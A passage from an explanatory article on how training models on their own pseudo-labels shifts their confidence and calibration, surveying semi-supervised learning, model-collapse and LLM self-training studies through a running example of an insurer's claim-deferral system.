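The identity applies only to the average update. If retraining set the model's confidence on theft to the share of "pay" among 100 sampled labels, that confidence would typically move up or down by about 3 points per round by chance. Under the identity, a model that is overconfident by 32 points would also stay overconfident by 32 points on average.

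Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, describe how training may also leave a model unchanged when no labels are sampled. They consider *soft labels*, which record the model's full probabilities, such as 92% "pay" and 8% "refuse". The prediction then equals the label, so the slope is zero.

### What the threshold does to this argument

A claims classifier always gives its most probable answer instead of sampling, so it labels all 100 theft claims "pay" and produces none of the eight "refuse" labels that would have balanced them.

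Sampling wouldn't help the insurer either, as long as it kept its confidence threshold. The probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so only the more probable answer can pass a threshold above 0.5. If the model sampled "refuse" on a theft claim, the system would defer the claim because that answer's confidence would be only 8%. The 92 "pay" answers would pass and become labels.

The adjuster would then label the other eight claims, but that isn't enough to restore the balance. The 92 accepted answers push the log-odds up by a total of 7.36. On each of the eight deferred claims, the adjuster's label pushes them down by 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32 on average, for a total of 2.56. The sum is still an upward push of 4.8, or 0.048 per claim. In general, the average slope is

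*p*(*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(*p* − *a*) = −*a*(1 − *p*),

which is negative unless the model is always wrong or already certain.

The same holds with more than two possible answers, because at most one of them can have a probability above 0.5. With a lower threshold, several answers to the same case could pass. The result is less clear-cut for a language model that writes free text, because the probability is spread over many wordings and the system may filter on a separately stated confidence. But any filter that favours the model's most likely answers removes some of the labels that the identity depends on, as does a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers.

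Kumar and colleagues also describe how a model whose labels always match its top answers can push its loss towards the minimum by multiplying all its weights by a large number. Its answers stay the same, but its confidence in each one moves towards 100%. For the linear classifiers they analyse, this is the same as lowering the temperature, as in the insurer's table of five retraining rounds.

Such labels can still help a model keep up with gradually changing data, such as images of digits rotated further and further. *Regularisation*, meaning techniques that stop a network from fitting its labels too closely or with very large weights, makes it harder for the model to become more confident just by scaling up, so it has to move its decision boundary instead. In the paper's experiments, training on the model's top answers with regularisation reached 84% accuracy on the most rotated digits,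 compared with 46% for top answers without regularisation and 44% for soft labels. The upward pressure on confidence is therefore part of what makes self-training useful.

### Pseudo-labels as entropy minimisation

Researchers in *semi-supervised learning*, which combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones, wanted confidence to rise. Their measure of a model's uncertainty is *entropy*. With two possible answers, it is

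−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is 0.69 at a confidence of 50%, 0.28 at 92% and zero at certainty.

Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed training a classifier to maximise

(fit to the labelled cases) − *λ* × (entropy on the unlabelled cases),

where fit is the total log-probability of the correct labels and *λ* sets how much the unlabelled cases count. They showed that a form of self-training is the special case *λ* = 1. Their reason for wanting low entropy was an assumption about the data. If the classes form well-separated clusters, the boundary between them should run through the empty space, where few cases lie. A model that is unsure about many cases has probably drawn its boundary through the middle of a cluster.

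Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to deep networks by using the model's top answer on each unlabelled image as that image's label, with no confidence threshold. Lee called this "in effect equivalent to Entropy Regularization", which is Grandvalet and Bengio's method. In one experiment, a network learned handwritten digits from 600 labelled images, with or without pseudo-labels on about 60,000 others. The pseudo-labels cut the average entropy from 0.035 to 0.007 on the unlabelled images and from 0.032 to 0.011 on test images that the network had never trained on, so the higher confidence carried over to new images. The error rate on the test images also fell from 8.6% to 5.0%, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. Lee didn't measure calibration, which would have shown how much.

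Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation both push a model towards certainty, but by different amounts at a given confidence, so "equivalent" is a little too strong. At a confidence of 55%, a pseudo-label pushes the log-odds up by 0.45 and entropy minimisation by only 0.05. At 92%, the pushes are 0.08 and 0.18. *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) identifies the quantity that pseudo-labels minimise as the *min-entropy*, −ln of the highest probability. It objects that pseudo-labels push hard on uncertain predictions early in training, when many of them are wrong, and that the model may never recover. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) argues that minimising the min-entropy is a cause of overconfidence in modern image classifiers. These classifiers label a lightly altered copy of an image and train on a heavily altered one. In more than 80% of the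 cases used, the model gives both copies the same answer, and the loss is then exactly the min-entropy. A 90% threshold excludes the uncertain predictions and limits each push to 0.1, but the push is still towards higher confidence.

Training on soft labels leaves the model unchanged, while entropy minimisation sharpens it, even though the two losses have the same formula. *A Simple Semi-Supervised Learning Framework for Object Detection* (2020) explains that soft labels stay fixed while the model's prediction moves, whereas entropy minimisation treats the prediction and its target as the same quantity and moves both. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used soft labels partly to reduce overfitting to wrong answers, but added an entropy penalty because soft labels alone gave the network too little guidance. A team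 that switches to soft labels to prevent sharpening should check that its training recipe doesn't also include such a penalty.

Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on the starting model and the data. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that have learned a misleading clue, which was correlated with the right answer in the old labelled data but is unrelated to it in the new data. For an insurer, this might be a postcode that happened to be common among fraudulent claims one year. They proved that self-training on the new data makes a linear classifier stop using the clue entirely if the classes are well separated and the classifier starts out reasonably accurate and doesn't rely too much on the clue. If the classifier relies only on the clue, self-training makes it rely on the clue more, because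 larger weights make every prediction more certain.

Grandvalet and Bengio tested their method on generated data that broke the assumption about clusters, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster. The method did about as well as training on the labelled cases alone, because they chose *λ* by checking the classifier against labelled cases it hadn't trained on, which led them to a value close to zero. The insurer can't make that check on its theft claims because it has no human labels for them. The assumption fails for these same claims, since 40% of them look just like the others but have a different right answer.

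## What did experiments on self-labelled classifiers find?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from image classification. Researchers take images with known labels, hide all but a few of the labels, and train a network on those few plus its own pseudo-labels for the other images. Because they still have the hidden labels, they can check every pseudo-label, which the insurer can't do with its accepted claims. Training on pseudo-labels usually made the classifiers more accurate. But with one widely used method, the networks' average confidence was just over 90% whether they were right on 56% of images or 77%.

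### Pseudo-labels without a threshold

The 2019 study by Arazo and colleagues made confirmation bias a standard topic in this field. It used four image sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. SVHN has about 73,000 images of house numbers, and Mini-ImageNet has 100 categories of somewhat larger photographs. The network first trained on the labelled images alone. It then gave every unlabelled image a soft label, made up of the probabilities it assigned to each category, and replaced these labels after each pass through the data. The study set no confidence threshold, so the network also trained on guesses it had little confidence in.

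With 4,000 human labels on CIFAR-10, this simple version had an error rate of 11.4%. Training on the labelled images alone gave 19.3%, so the pseudo-labels clearly helped. With 500 labels, they seem to have harmed performance, since the error rate was 52.4%, compared with 43.6% for a network trained only on the labelled images. This second comparison is rough, because the network trained only on labelled images had extra regularisation and a different set of test images.

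Arazo and colleagues then made two changes. The first was *mixup*, which blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog", so the network rarely has complete certainty as its target. The second change concerned the *batch*, the group of images used in one training step. With 500 labels among 50,000 images, a random batch of 100 contains one human label on average, and the researchers raised this to at least 16. These were the error rates on images held back for checking:

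| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With at least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

Mixup accounted for most of the improvement when labels were plentiful, but with only 500 labels, neither change was enough alone. Increasing the number of human labels per batch to 64 sent the error rate in the 500-label test back up to 19.4%, probably because the network trained on the same few images so often that it memorised them. A different network still had an error rate of 29.5% with both changes and 500 labels, and it needed further regularisation and more varied images to reach 10.9%.

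The failure is visible in a toy problem called "two moons", in which 1,000 points form two interlocking crescents, with four labelled points in each. The correct boundary curves through the gap between the crescents. The simple version drew a straight line, which can't separate the crescents. Points on the wrong side of the line received wrong pseudo-labels, and training on those labels kept the line where it was. Mixup bent the boundary towards the gap, and adding more human labels per batch improved it further.

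Arazo and colleagues also tracked the network's confidence on images it misclassified. In the simple version, this confidence rose steeply during training, and both changes reduced it. The rise is direct evidence of confirmation bias, but it doesn't show whether calibration got worse, because confidence may also have risen on the images the network classified correctly.

### What a threshold does to pseudo-labels

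The next step was to train only on confident pseudo-labels, and *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) made this the standard approach. Like some other classifiers, FixMatch labels a lightly altered copy of an image and trains on a heavily altered one. At each training step, it ignores any image that the network labels with less than 95% confidence.

Few images pass the threshold early in training, and more pass as confidence rises. Sohn and colleagues suggested that this gives the network a natural curriculum without a separately designed one.

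With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary pseudo-labelling. The threshold doesn't account for all of the improvement, since Sohn and colleagues considered the use of two different copies crucial.

A high threshold can also exclude correct pseudo-labels. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a trade-off between the quantity and the quality of pseudo-labels. With a simple cut-off, quantity corresponds to coverage, and quality is one minus the accepted error rate. In the paper's two-moons test, which used four labelled points in total, a high fixed threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels.

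*FlexMatch* (2021) had tried to recover such labels by lowering the threshold for categories that are hard for the network to learn. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, this cut the error rate from 7.5% to 5.0%. But in the two-moons test, about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong.

A lower threshold doesn't always produce a higher error rate. *FreeMatch* (2022) reports that FixMatch's error rate on CIFAR-10, again with 40 labels, was 7.5% at a threshold of 0.95, 15.6% at 0.75, 16.3% at 0.5 and 11.8% at 0.25. FlexMatch's error rate rose steadily from 5.0% to 18.8% as the threshold fell over the same range. The paper notes that with only 10 labels, a very high threshold can exclude so many images that the network overfits the few it has.

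SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a gradual weight. If *c* is the confidence on an image, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the network's recent confidences, the image's weight in training is

exp(−(*c* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) when *c* is below *μ*, and 1 otherwise.

An image whose confidence is one standard deviation below the mean counts for 0.61 of a full label, and an image two standard deviations below counts for 0.14. The mean moves with the network's confidence, so if confidence rose by five points on every image, the weights would eventually return to their earlier values, whereas a fixed threshold would let more images in. But relative weights also don't show when the network has become overconfident about every image.

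### How many human labels it takes

The damage from wrong pseudo-labels depends heavily on how good the network is when it starts labelling. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) tested FlexMatch on the two moons with 2, 5, 10 and 20 labels per crescent. By the end of training, the pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels, but much less accurate with 2. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch reached 94.9% accuracy with 40 labels, close to the 95.4% of a network trained on every label. With 10 labels, one per category on average, its accuracy was 59.1%.

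On the two moons dataset, the network corrected few of its remaining wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 training steps. Wen and colleagues also tried supplying better pseudo-labels for a short period, either at the start of training or one quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The earlier they did this, the more it helped.

An insurer's model trained on years of adjusters' decisions is far from this collapse for common claims. It could be close for a new type of claim, where it has had only a few examples to learn from but is already confident enough to answer.

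Human labels can also steer the pseudo-labels directly. In the method of Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, one network, the teacher, labels a batch of images, and a second network, the student, takes one training step on those labels. The researchers then test the student on images with human labels and adjust the teacher so that its labels would have left the student with a lower loss. If *T* and *S* are the weights of the two networks and *η* is the size of the step, the teacher's training minimises

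(loss on human labels) at *S* − *η* × (slope of the student's loss on the teacher's labels),

where the slope depends on *T* through the labels.

In a two-moons test with six labelled points, ordinary pseudo-labelling typically misclassified half the points, including some of the labelled ones. The version with feedback found the right boundary much more often. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for a network trained on all the labels. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it reached 73.9% with a tenth of the labels, compared with 76.9% for a network trained on all the labels. With all of ImageNet's labels and a huge collection of unlabelled images, it set a record of 90.2%.

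Pham and colleagues aimed for accuracy, and their results don't show whether confidence still matched it. The feedback also depends on which images people have labelled. If the insurer used this method with human labels only for deferred claims, a teacher that mislabelled theft claims would be penalised only if its wrong labels also made the student worse on the deferred claims.

### Did confidence stay in line with accuracy?

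Researchers paid little attention to calibration until these methods were very accurate. Mishra and colleagues found that three of the methods were more accurate but worse calibrated than a network trained only on the human labels from CIFAR-100. On one category of STL-10, a set of photographs with many unlabelled images, pseudo-labelling also raised the network's highest raw scores for wrong answers from about 7.5 to 12.5.

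*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest set of measurements. When FixMatch or FlexMatch was more than 90% confident about a CIFAR-100 image, it was right less than 65% of the time. If an organisation deployed either network with a 90% confidence threshold, more than 35% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

The table shows their results for FixMatch. The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives the network's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level. If it was underconfident at some levels, its average confidence was lower than this sum.

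| Image set | Human labels per category | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 55.6% | 35.9 points | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 70.1% | 21.2 points | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.1% | 15.7 points | 93% |
| STL-10 | 4 | 63.7% | 32.7 points | 96% |
| STL-10 | 100 | 93.8% | 4.2 points | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92.7% | 5.4 points | 98% |
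| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 95.7% | 2.7 points | 98% |

On each image set, the networks' confidence hardly depended on their accuracy. This is expected, because the slope *p* − 1 doesn't depend on accuracy. The networks with small calibration errors were those accurate enough to match their confidence.

That also means pseudo-labels can improve calibration by improving accuracy. On STL-10, a network trained only on labelled images had an accuracy of 65.6% and a calibration error of 24.1 points. FixMatch with 100 labels per category had an accuracy of 93.8% and a calibration error of 4.2 points. With only four labels per category, FixMatch was slightly less accurate than the supervised network and had a larger calibration error.

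Baghershahi and Medya (2025) make the most optimistic claim about calibration. In *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt*, they report that it generally improved after training on confident pseudo-labels. They worked with networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. They froze the network and trained only a small set of numbers added to its inputs, without human labels for the new data. They also penalised the network for giving too many cases the same answer.

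The gains were small and uneven. On a set of molecules called DHFR, the calibration error fell from 10.5 points to about 10. On web pages from a university in Texas, it fell from 21.3 to 16.2 at one threshold. On two other sets, it stayed the same or rose slightly, depending on the threshold. The error may not have grown much because the network was frozen and couldn't become more confident by scaling up its own weights, as the insurer's model can when it retrains. The threshold also didn't guarantee reliable labels. On DHFR, answers with more than 90% confidence were right 82.5% of the time.

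Other methods restrain confidence during training. MixMatch, an older method that uses mixup and averages the network's predictions over several copies of an image, was surprisingly well calibrated in Mishra and colleagues' tests, though much less accurate than the best newer methods. When they penalised large differences between the raw scores in FreeMatch, both calibration and accuracy improved on STL-10 with 40 labels. Its calibration error fell from 10.5 to 3.7 points, and its error rate from 14.9% to 13.2%. *SpikeMatch* (2025), which uses networks that communicate in discrete pulses, reports less overconfidence than FixMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch.

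Mixup depends on having enough correct labels. Rahman and colleagues added random mixup to FixMatch on CIFAR-100. With 25 labels per category, the calibration error fell from 21.2 to 14.8 points and the error rate from 29.9% to 27.2%. With four labels per category, calibration got worse and the error rate rose from 44.5% to 50.5%. They attribute such failures to blending two images that both have wrong pseudo-labels. Their own method always blends a pseudo-labelled image with a human-labelled one, and with four labels per category it did slightly better than FixMatch on both measures.

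So the good outcomes come mostly from networks that were already fairly accurate when they began labelling, on data where pseudo-labels could improve their accuracy further, or from training that held confidence down. An operator still can't use calibration error alone to estimate the likely damage. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) derives a limit on how far miscalibrated pseudo-labels can bias a later estimate, but only for a restricted kind of regression. It finds no such limit in earlier work.

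### Discarded cases and deferred cases

Unlike all these classifiers, a deferring system gets a human label when its confidence is below the threshold. FixMatch ignores such an image and SoftMatch gives it less weight, but the insurer sends the claim to an adjuster, who labels it. The insurer's model therefore receives new human labels in every round, on the cases where its confidence is lowest, while the image classifiers have only the few human labels they started with. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate the danger of self-labelling for the insurer.

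In another respect, these experiments may make the insurer's system look safer. FixMatch works out its pseudo-labels afresh at every training step, so a wrong one disappears if the network's prediction changes, whereas the insurer's claims database keeps wrong labels. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (Ding, Yin and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that also kept its pseudo-labels. It matched entries in a Chinese database of facts with their English counterparts, starting from about 4,500 known pairs, and in each round it added the matches that passed a threshold to its training data. Both correct and wrong matches accumulated over the rounds. The researchers removed many of the errors by allowing each entry only one counterpart and keeping only matches on which several separately trained models agreed.

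The human labels in these experiments also cover different cases from those a model defers. With 10 labels on CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues got 76.7% accuracy when people labelled typical images, near the centre of a cluster, and 58.2% when they labelled random ones. Deferral picks out untypical cases, though that may matter little once a model has thousands of labels. Researchers usually choose the labelled images at random, so they can include images that the network would otherwise get wrong with high confidence. An adjuster who sees only deferred claims never labels a claim of that kind, however many claims they label.

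## Do language models become overconfident when trained on their own answers?

In the experiment closest to the insurer's loop, a small language model became overconfident by about 5 points over five rounds of training on its own answers, while its accuracy hardly changed. Sumit and colleagues argue that training on exact samples leaves confidence unchanged on average, and they ran the experiment to see how far a real training procedure departs from that result.

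### Five rounds of self-training

The researchers started with Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, and the researchers trained it on all its answers, right or wrong, in two passes. The retrained model then answered the questions in the next round. The researchers ran the whole loop three times, with different random choices in sampling and training.

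They tested each model on 600 multiple-choice exam questions outside the training list. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option, corrected for any general preference for particular letters.

The model was badly overconfident before any self-training, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. Confidence had little room to rise, and any change that lowered it would have looked like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the original model with a temperature of about 10.5 and applied the same temperature to the model from the fifth round. They define *drift* as the average confidence minus the accuracy after this correction. An insurer that calibrated its model once and then kept retraining it would be in the same position.

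| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Drift | calibrated | +4.9 points |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The change in AUROC was within chance, and accuracy did not deteriorate in any run. The drift was similar in all three runs.

A drift of 4.9 points suggests that the earlier table, which multiplied the log-odds by 1.25 in each round, inflated confidence too quickly. In the same invented claims model, that drift corresponds to a factor of about 1.07 per round, or 1.4 over all five rounds. The deferral rate would then fall from 80% to about 66%, rather than to 34.5% as in the table, and the accepted error rate would rise from 5% to 8.6%, rather than to 16.4%.

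The damage was smaller still when measured by expected calibration error, a common measure. After five rounds, this error was 9.0 points with the old temperature and 8.9 points with one refitted on labelled questions. In two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, refitting lowered the error by 0.2 and 1.8 points. An operator who tracked only this measure would have seen little reason to recalibrate.

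### The most confident answers

For a deferring system, the last row of the table matters most, because the system accepts the answers at the top of the confidence ranking. The original model got 16 of its 120 most confident answers (a fifth of the test) wrong, and the models from the fifth round got 24 of theirs wrong on average. If an operator had accepted those answers and deferred the other 480 questions, the deferral rate would have stayed at 80% while the error rate among accepted answers rose from 13.3% to 20%.

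In the invented example, the accepted error rate rose only because more cases crossed the threshold. Here it rises even if the number of accepted cases stays the same. Recalibrating the model would leave the extra mistakes near the top of the ranking.

The change barely affects AUROC because AUROC gives just as much weight to answers far down the ranking, which the system would defer anyway. Average confidence doesn't reveal the change either. When Sumit and colleagues trained on a random half of each round's answers, the drift was close to zero, but accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers still fell to 81.7%.

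With only 120 questions, chance could account for several points of such a drop. *Average precision*, which summarizes the whole ranking and gives extra weight to the top, is better evidence. It fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and in each of the three runs the fall was larger than the choice of test questions could easily explain. But these results come from one small model and one test, with confidence taken from option letters. A system that reads claims and writes out its decisions might behave differently.

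### Repetition and truncated sampling

The standard loop departs from training on fresh, exact samples in two ways.

One is *top-p sampling*, a common setting for how a language model chooses each *token* (a word or part of a word). With a value of 0.95, the model samples from only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. If one token has a probability of 95% or more, the model always writes it. This was true of 73% of steps in the first round and 90% after five rounds. As the model becomes more confident, top-p sampling removes more of the unusual answers that would have limited its confidence.

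The other is repetition. Suppose the model is evenly split between two answers to a question. The first pass over the data moves it towards whichever answer it happened to produce. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards that answer, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample, and training on it again pushes the model further in the same direction.

Sumit and colleagues removed these causes separately and together. They measured the model's average per-token entropy on the answers it generated for training. In the standard loop, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117 over four rounds, or about 20% per round.

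| Answers used | Passes over each answer | Sampling | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 2 | truncated | 79.5% | 3 |
| All 3,000 | 2 | exact | 85.6% | 1 |
| Random half | 2 | truncated | 88.1% | 3 |
| All 3,000 | 1 | truncated | 94.4% | 3 |
| All 3,000 | 1 | exact | 100.3% | 1 |

Repetition had the larger effect. Training twice on half the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, but the model lost about twice as much entropy per round. With a single pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, as the theory predicts, though that was only one run.

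Although entropy stayed flat in the same run, the model's confidence on the multiple-choice test ended 7.3 points too low. The entropy of a model's written answers and its confidence in a chosen option are separate quantities, so an operator has to check whichever one the threshold uses.

A claims system that always gives its most probable answer is an extreme case of truncation, since it cuts off every alternative. If the insurer also trains for several passes, both causes are present.

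### Keeping only the confident answers

The standard loop has no confidence threshold. Sumit and colleagues came closer to a deferring system in a single run where they trained only on the more confident half of each round's answers. The drift was +4.6 points, nearly as much as the +4.9 points from training on all the answers, while training on a random half gave −0.3 points. The model also lost entropy faster with the confident half than with the random half.

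The slope calculation for accepted claims would predict this result, but one run isn't enough to establish it, since the three runs with a random half differed from one another by a couple of points.

Like FixMatch, the filter discarded doubtful answers instead of sending them to a person, which made the test harsher than the insurer's loop in that respect. But the filter always kept half the answers, whereas a fixed threshold would accept more as confidence rose.

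Selecting answers by correctness can work much better. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters for seven tasks. For maths and trivia questions, the model wrote its own training answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Averaged over the tasks, the trained model had a calibration error of 3.4 points and an AUROC of 0.879. Its accuracy on the maths problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. So a model's own answers can be good training material when something outside the model confirms them. The training data also included exercises in judging answers, which may explain part of the good calibration.

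Even a filter for correctness can damage a model's confidence if it leaves only easy cases. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state its confidence usefully. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Cacioli had it answer each of 2,000 other questions ten times and set a confidence target for each question based on the number of correct answers, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, paired with that question's target.

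Cacioli's original preregistered plan used only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low targets. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which is almost chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

When Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now assigned a confidence of either 5% or 95% to almost every answer. It was right on 77.1% of its 95% answers and 22.3% of its 5% answers. Randomly shuffled targets produced no such improvement, so the model had learned something about its own reliability. This was an unplanned follow-up on one model, and accuracy was as low as before.

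Accepted outputs are by definition all high-confidence cases, so they have the same gap as Cacioli's first training set. A language model that learned to state its confidence from them alone would have no examples of when to state low confidence. The deferred claims could provide such examples, but only if the insurer trains the model on how often its own answers to those claims were right, as well as on the adjuster's answers.

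### Model collapse and overconfidence

Researchers disagree about whether selecting a model's outputs makes repeated self-training safer. Most of this work concerns *model collapse*, the progressive loss of quality or variety when generative models train on the outputs of earlier ones. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially with each round of training unless the model gets enough real data. They also prove that, in their setting, a model can prevent this by using its own confidence to filter its outputs, even with no real data in later rounds.

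Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a result that seems to point the other way. They study a simple generative model that fits a bell curve to its data, draws new samples from the curve and adds them to the data before fitting again. Without selection, the data keep most of their variance; with 200 samples per round, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value. If each round keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the variance goes to zero, even though the original data stay in the dataset.

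When the target is the centre of the curve and each round keeps the closest half of the new samples, the kept samples have only 14% of the variance of the full set. Adding them to an equal number of original samples lowers the pool's variance to 57% of its original value after one round. It falls to 23% after five rounds and 14% after ten. The variance keeps falling, but more slowly each round, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

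Qiao and colleagues were mainly concerned about institutions such as hospitals that check synthetic data against their own narrow records. Their experiments with image generators selected new images that resembled a reference set of real ones. Selection reduced the loss of quality when the reference set was representative. When the set was skewed, two of the three standard selection methods gave worse results on CIFAR-10 than choosing images at random. All three still did better than random choice on photographs of faces, probably because faces are so alike that even a skewed set includes their main features. An insurer could create the same problem by judging accepted answers by their resemblance to the adjuster's cases, because those cases come only from deferred claims.

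The two proofs are compatible because they concern different filters. Qiao and colleagues' filter favours samples close to a target, and the harm in their experiments comes from a reference set that leaves out part of the world. Fu and colleagues filter by confidence, and according to Sumit and colleagues, the scores come from the original model, which stays fixed. Retraining therefore can't inflate them. In the insurer's system, the retrained model scores its own answers, so any inflation in one round affects which answers become labels in the next.

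A human or another outside verifier would avoid that problem, but it has to be accurate. According to Sumit and colleagues' summary, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that an outside verifier brings early gains, but these level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

A filter can prevent collapse without keeping a model calibrated. The invented model with inflated confidence never changes its answers, but its confidence keeps rising. A collapsed model can also be calibrated. Suppose three-quarters of all claims are valid and a model answers "pay" to every claim with 75% confidence. Its answers have lost all variety, but it is perfectly calibrated, and at a 90% threshold it would defer every claim.

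The same filter can therefore reduce the risk of collapse while increasing overconfidence. Discarding low-confidence answers removes many wrong labels, which protects accuracy, but it also removes the rarer labels that keep confidence down. In Sumit and colleagues' filter test, the confident half and the random half gave almost the same accuracy (56.2% and 56.4%) but very different drift. Fu and colleagues' theorem could hold for an insurer even as its adjusters saw fewer and fewer claims.

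Overconfidence might still lead to collapse later. *ForTIFAI* (2025) treats overconfidence in self-generated data as a driver of collapse, and *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that entropy and variety can shrink while accuracy looks stable or even improves. Sumit and colleagues planned a test of whether calibration deteriorates before accuracy does. The results supported this in one run and were inconclusive in the other two. Accuracy never fell during the five rounds, so the experiment was too short to show whether the rising confidence was an early sign of later decline.

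### Repeated revision without retraining

Confidence can also rise over repeated rounds without retraining. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied "self-improvement", which in most of its experiments meant repeated prompting. A model answered a multiple-choice question, wrote feedback on its answer and then revised the answer using that feedback. The model's weights stayed the same, so any change in confidence came from the text it had already written.

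They tested Llama-2-7B and a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both models were overconfident at the start. By the fifth round, their high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first. Sumit and colleagues found the same pattern after actual training. Revision also didn't reliably improve the answers. With basic prompting, Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds.

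Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on an existing set of self-correction examples. This improved Llama-2's calibration but worsened that of the DeepSeek-trained model, perhaps because the examples didn't suit a model that already reasoned well. Neither result shows what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own answers.

The researchers then compared three calibration schedules: once before the first round, once after the last, or after every round. Calibrating once after the last round gave a markedly lower calibration error than the other two schedules, and they favour it in their conclusion. In the abstract, they instead call calibration after every round the most effective, but the detailed results are a better guide. For Llama-2, calibrating before the first round or after every round left a larger error than not calibrating at all. Huang and colleagues suggest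 that each new revision shifts the model's confidence and undoes some of the earlier correction.

An insurer can't wait for a last round, because every retrained model starts deciding claims immediately. But the experiment gives a reason not to rely on a calibration from before the model's latest change. Sumit and colleagues measured a drift of 4.9 points using a temperature from before the first round, which is evidence of the same problem under real training.

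### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

Many systems get a confidence score by asking a language model how sure it is of the answer it just gave, which introduces a bias. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models give higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies the same answer.

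A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the model. The researchers placed an answer to an exam question in either a user message or a model message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

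| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A phrase between "very low" and "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The researchers did this with all four options for every question, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the answers came from the user, the total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. It was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, and for some wrong ones it went from almost zero to as much as 60%.

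The bias also appeared on questions without answer options, though its size varied widely. On school maths problems, the stated percentage was 30 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and less than 1 point higher for the larger Qwen3 model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it, then asking the model for a confidence score. On the multiple-choice questions, this lowered the open models' calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure, without retraining.

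These experiments measured how inflated a model's confidence is at a given moment. The researchers did not test whether the bias grows when a model trains on its own answers. If an insurer sets its threshold using checked answers, the threshold already allows for the average inflation, as long as the model receives its answers in the same form during the check and in daily use. If the insurer later changes that form, the same answers will get different confidence scores, and the deferral rate will change even though the model's accuracy has not.

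## Does reinforcement learning make models stop saying that they do not know?

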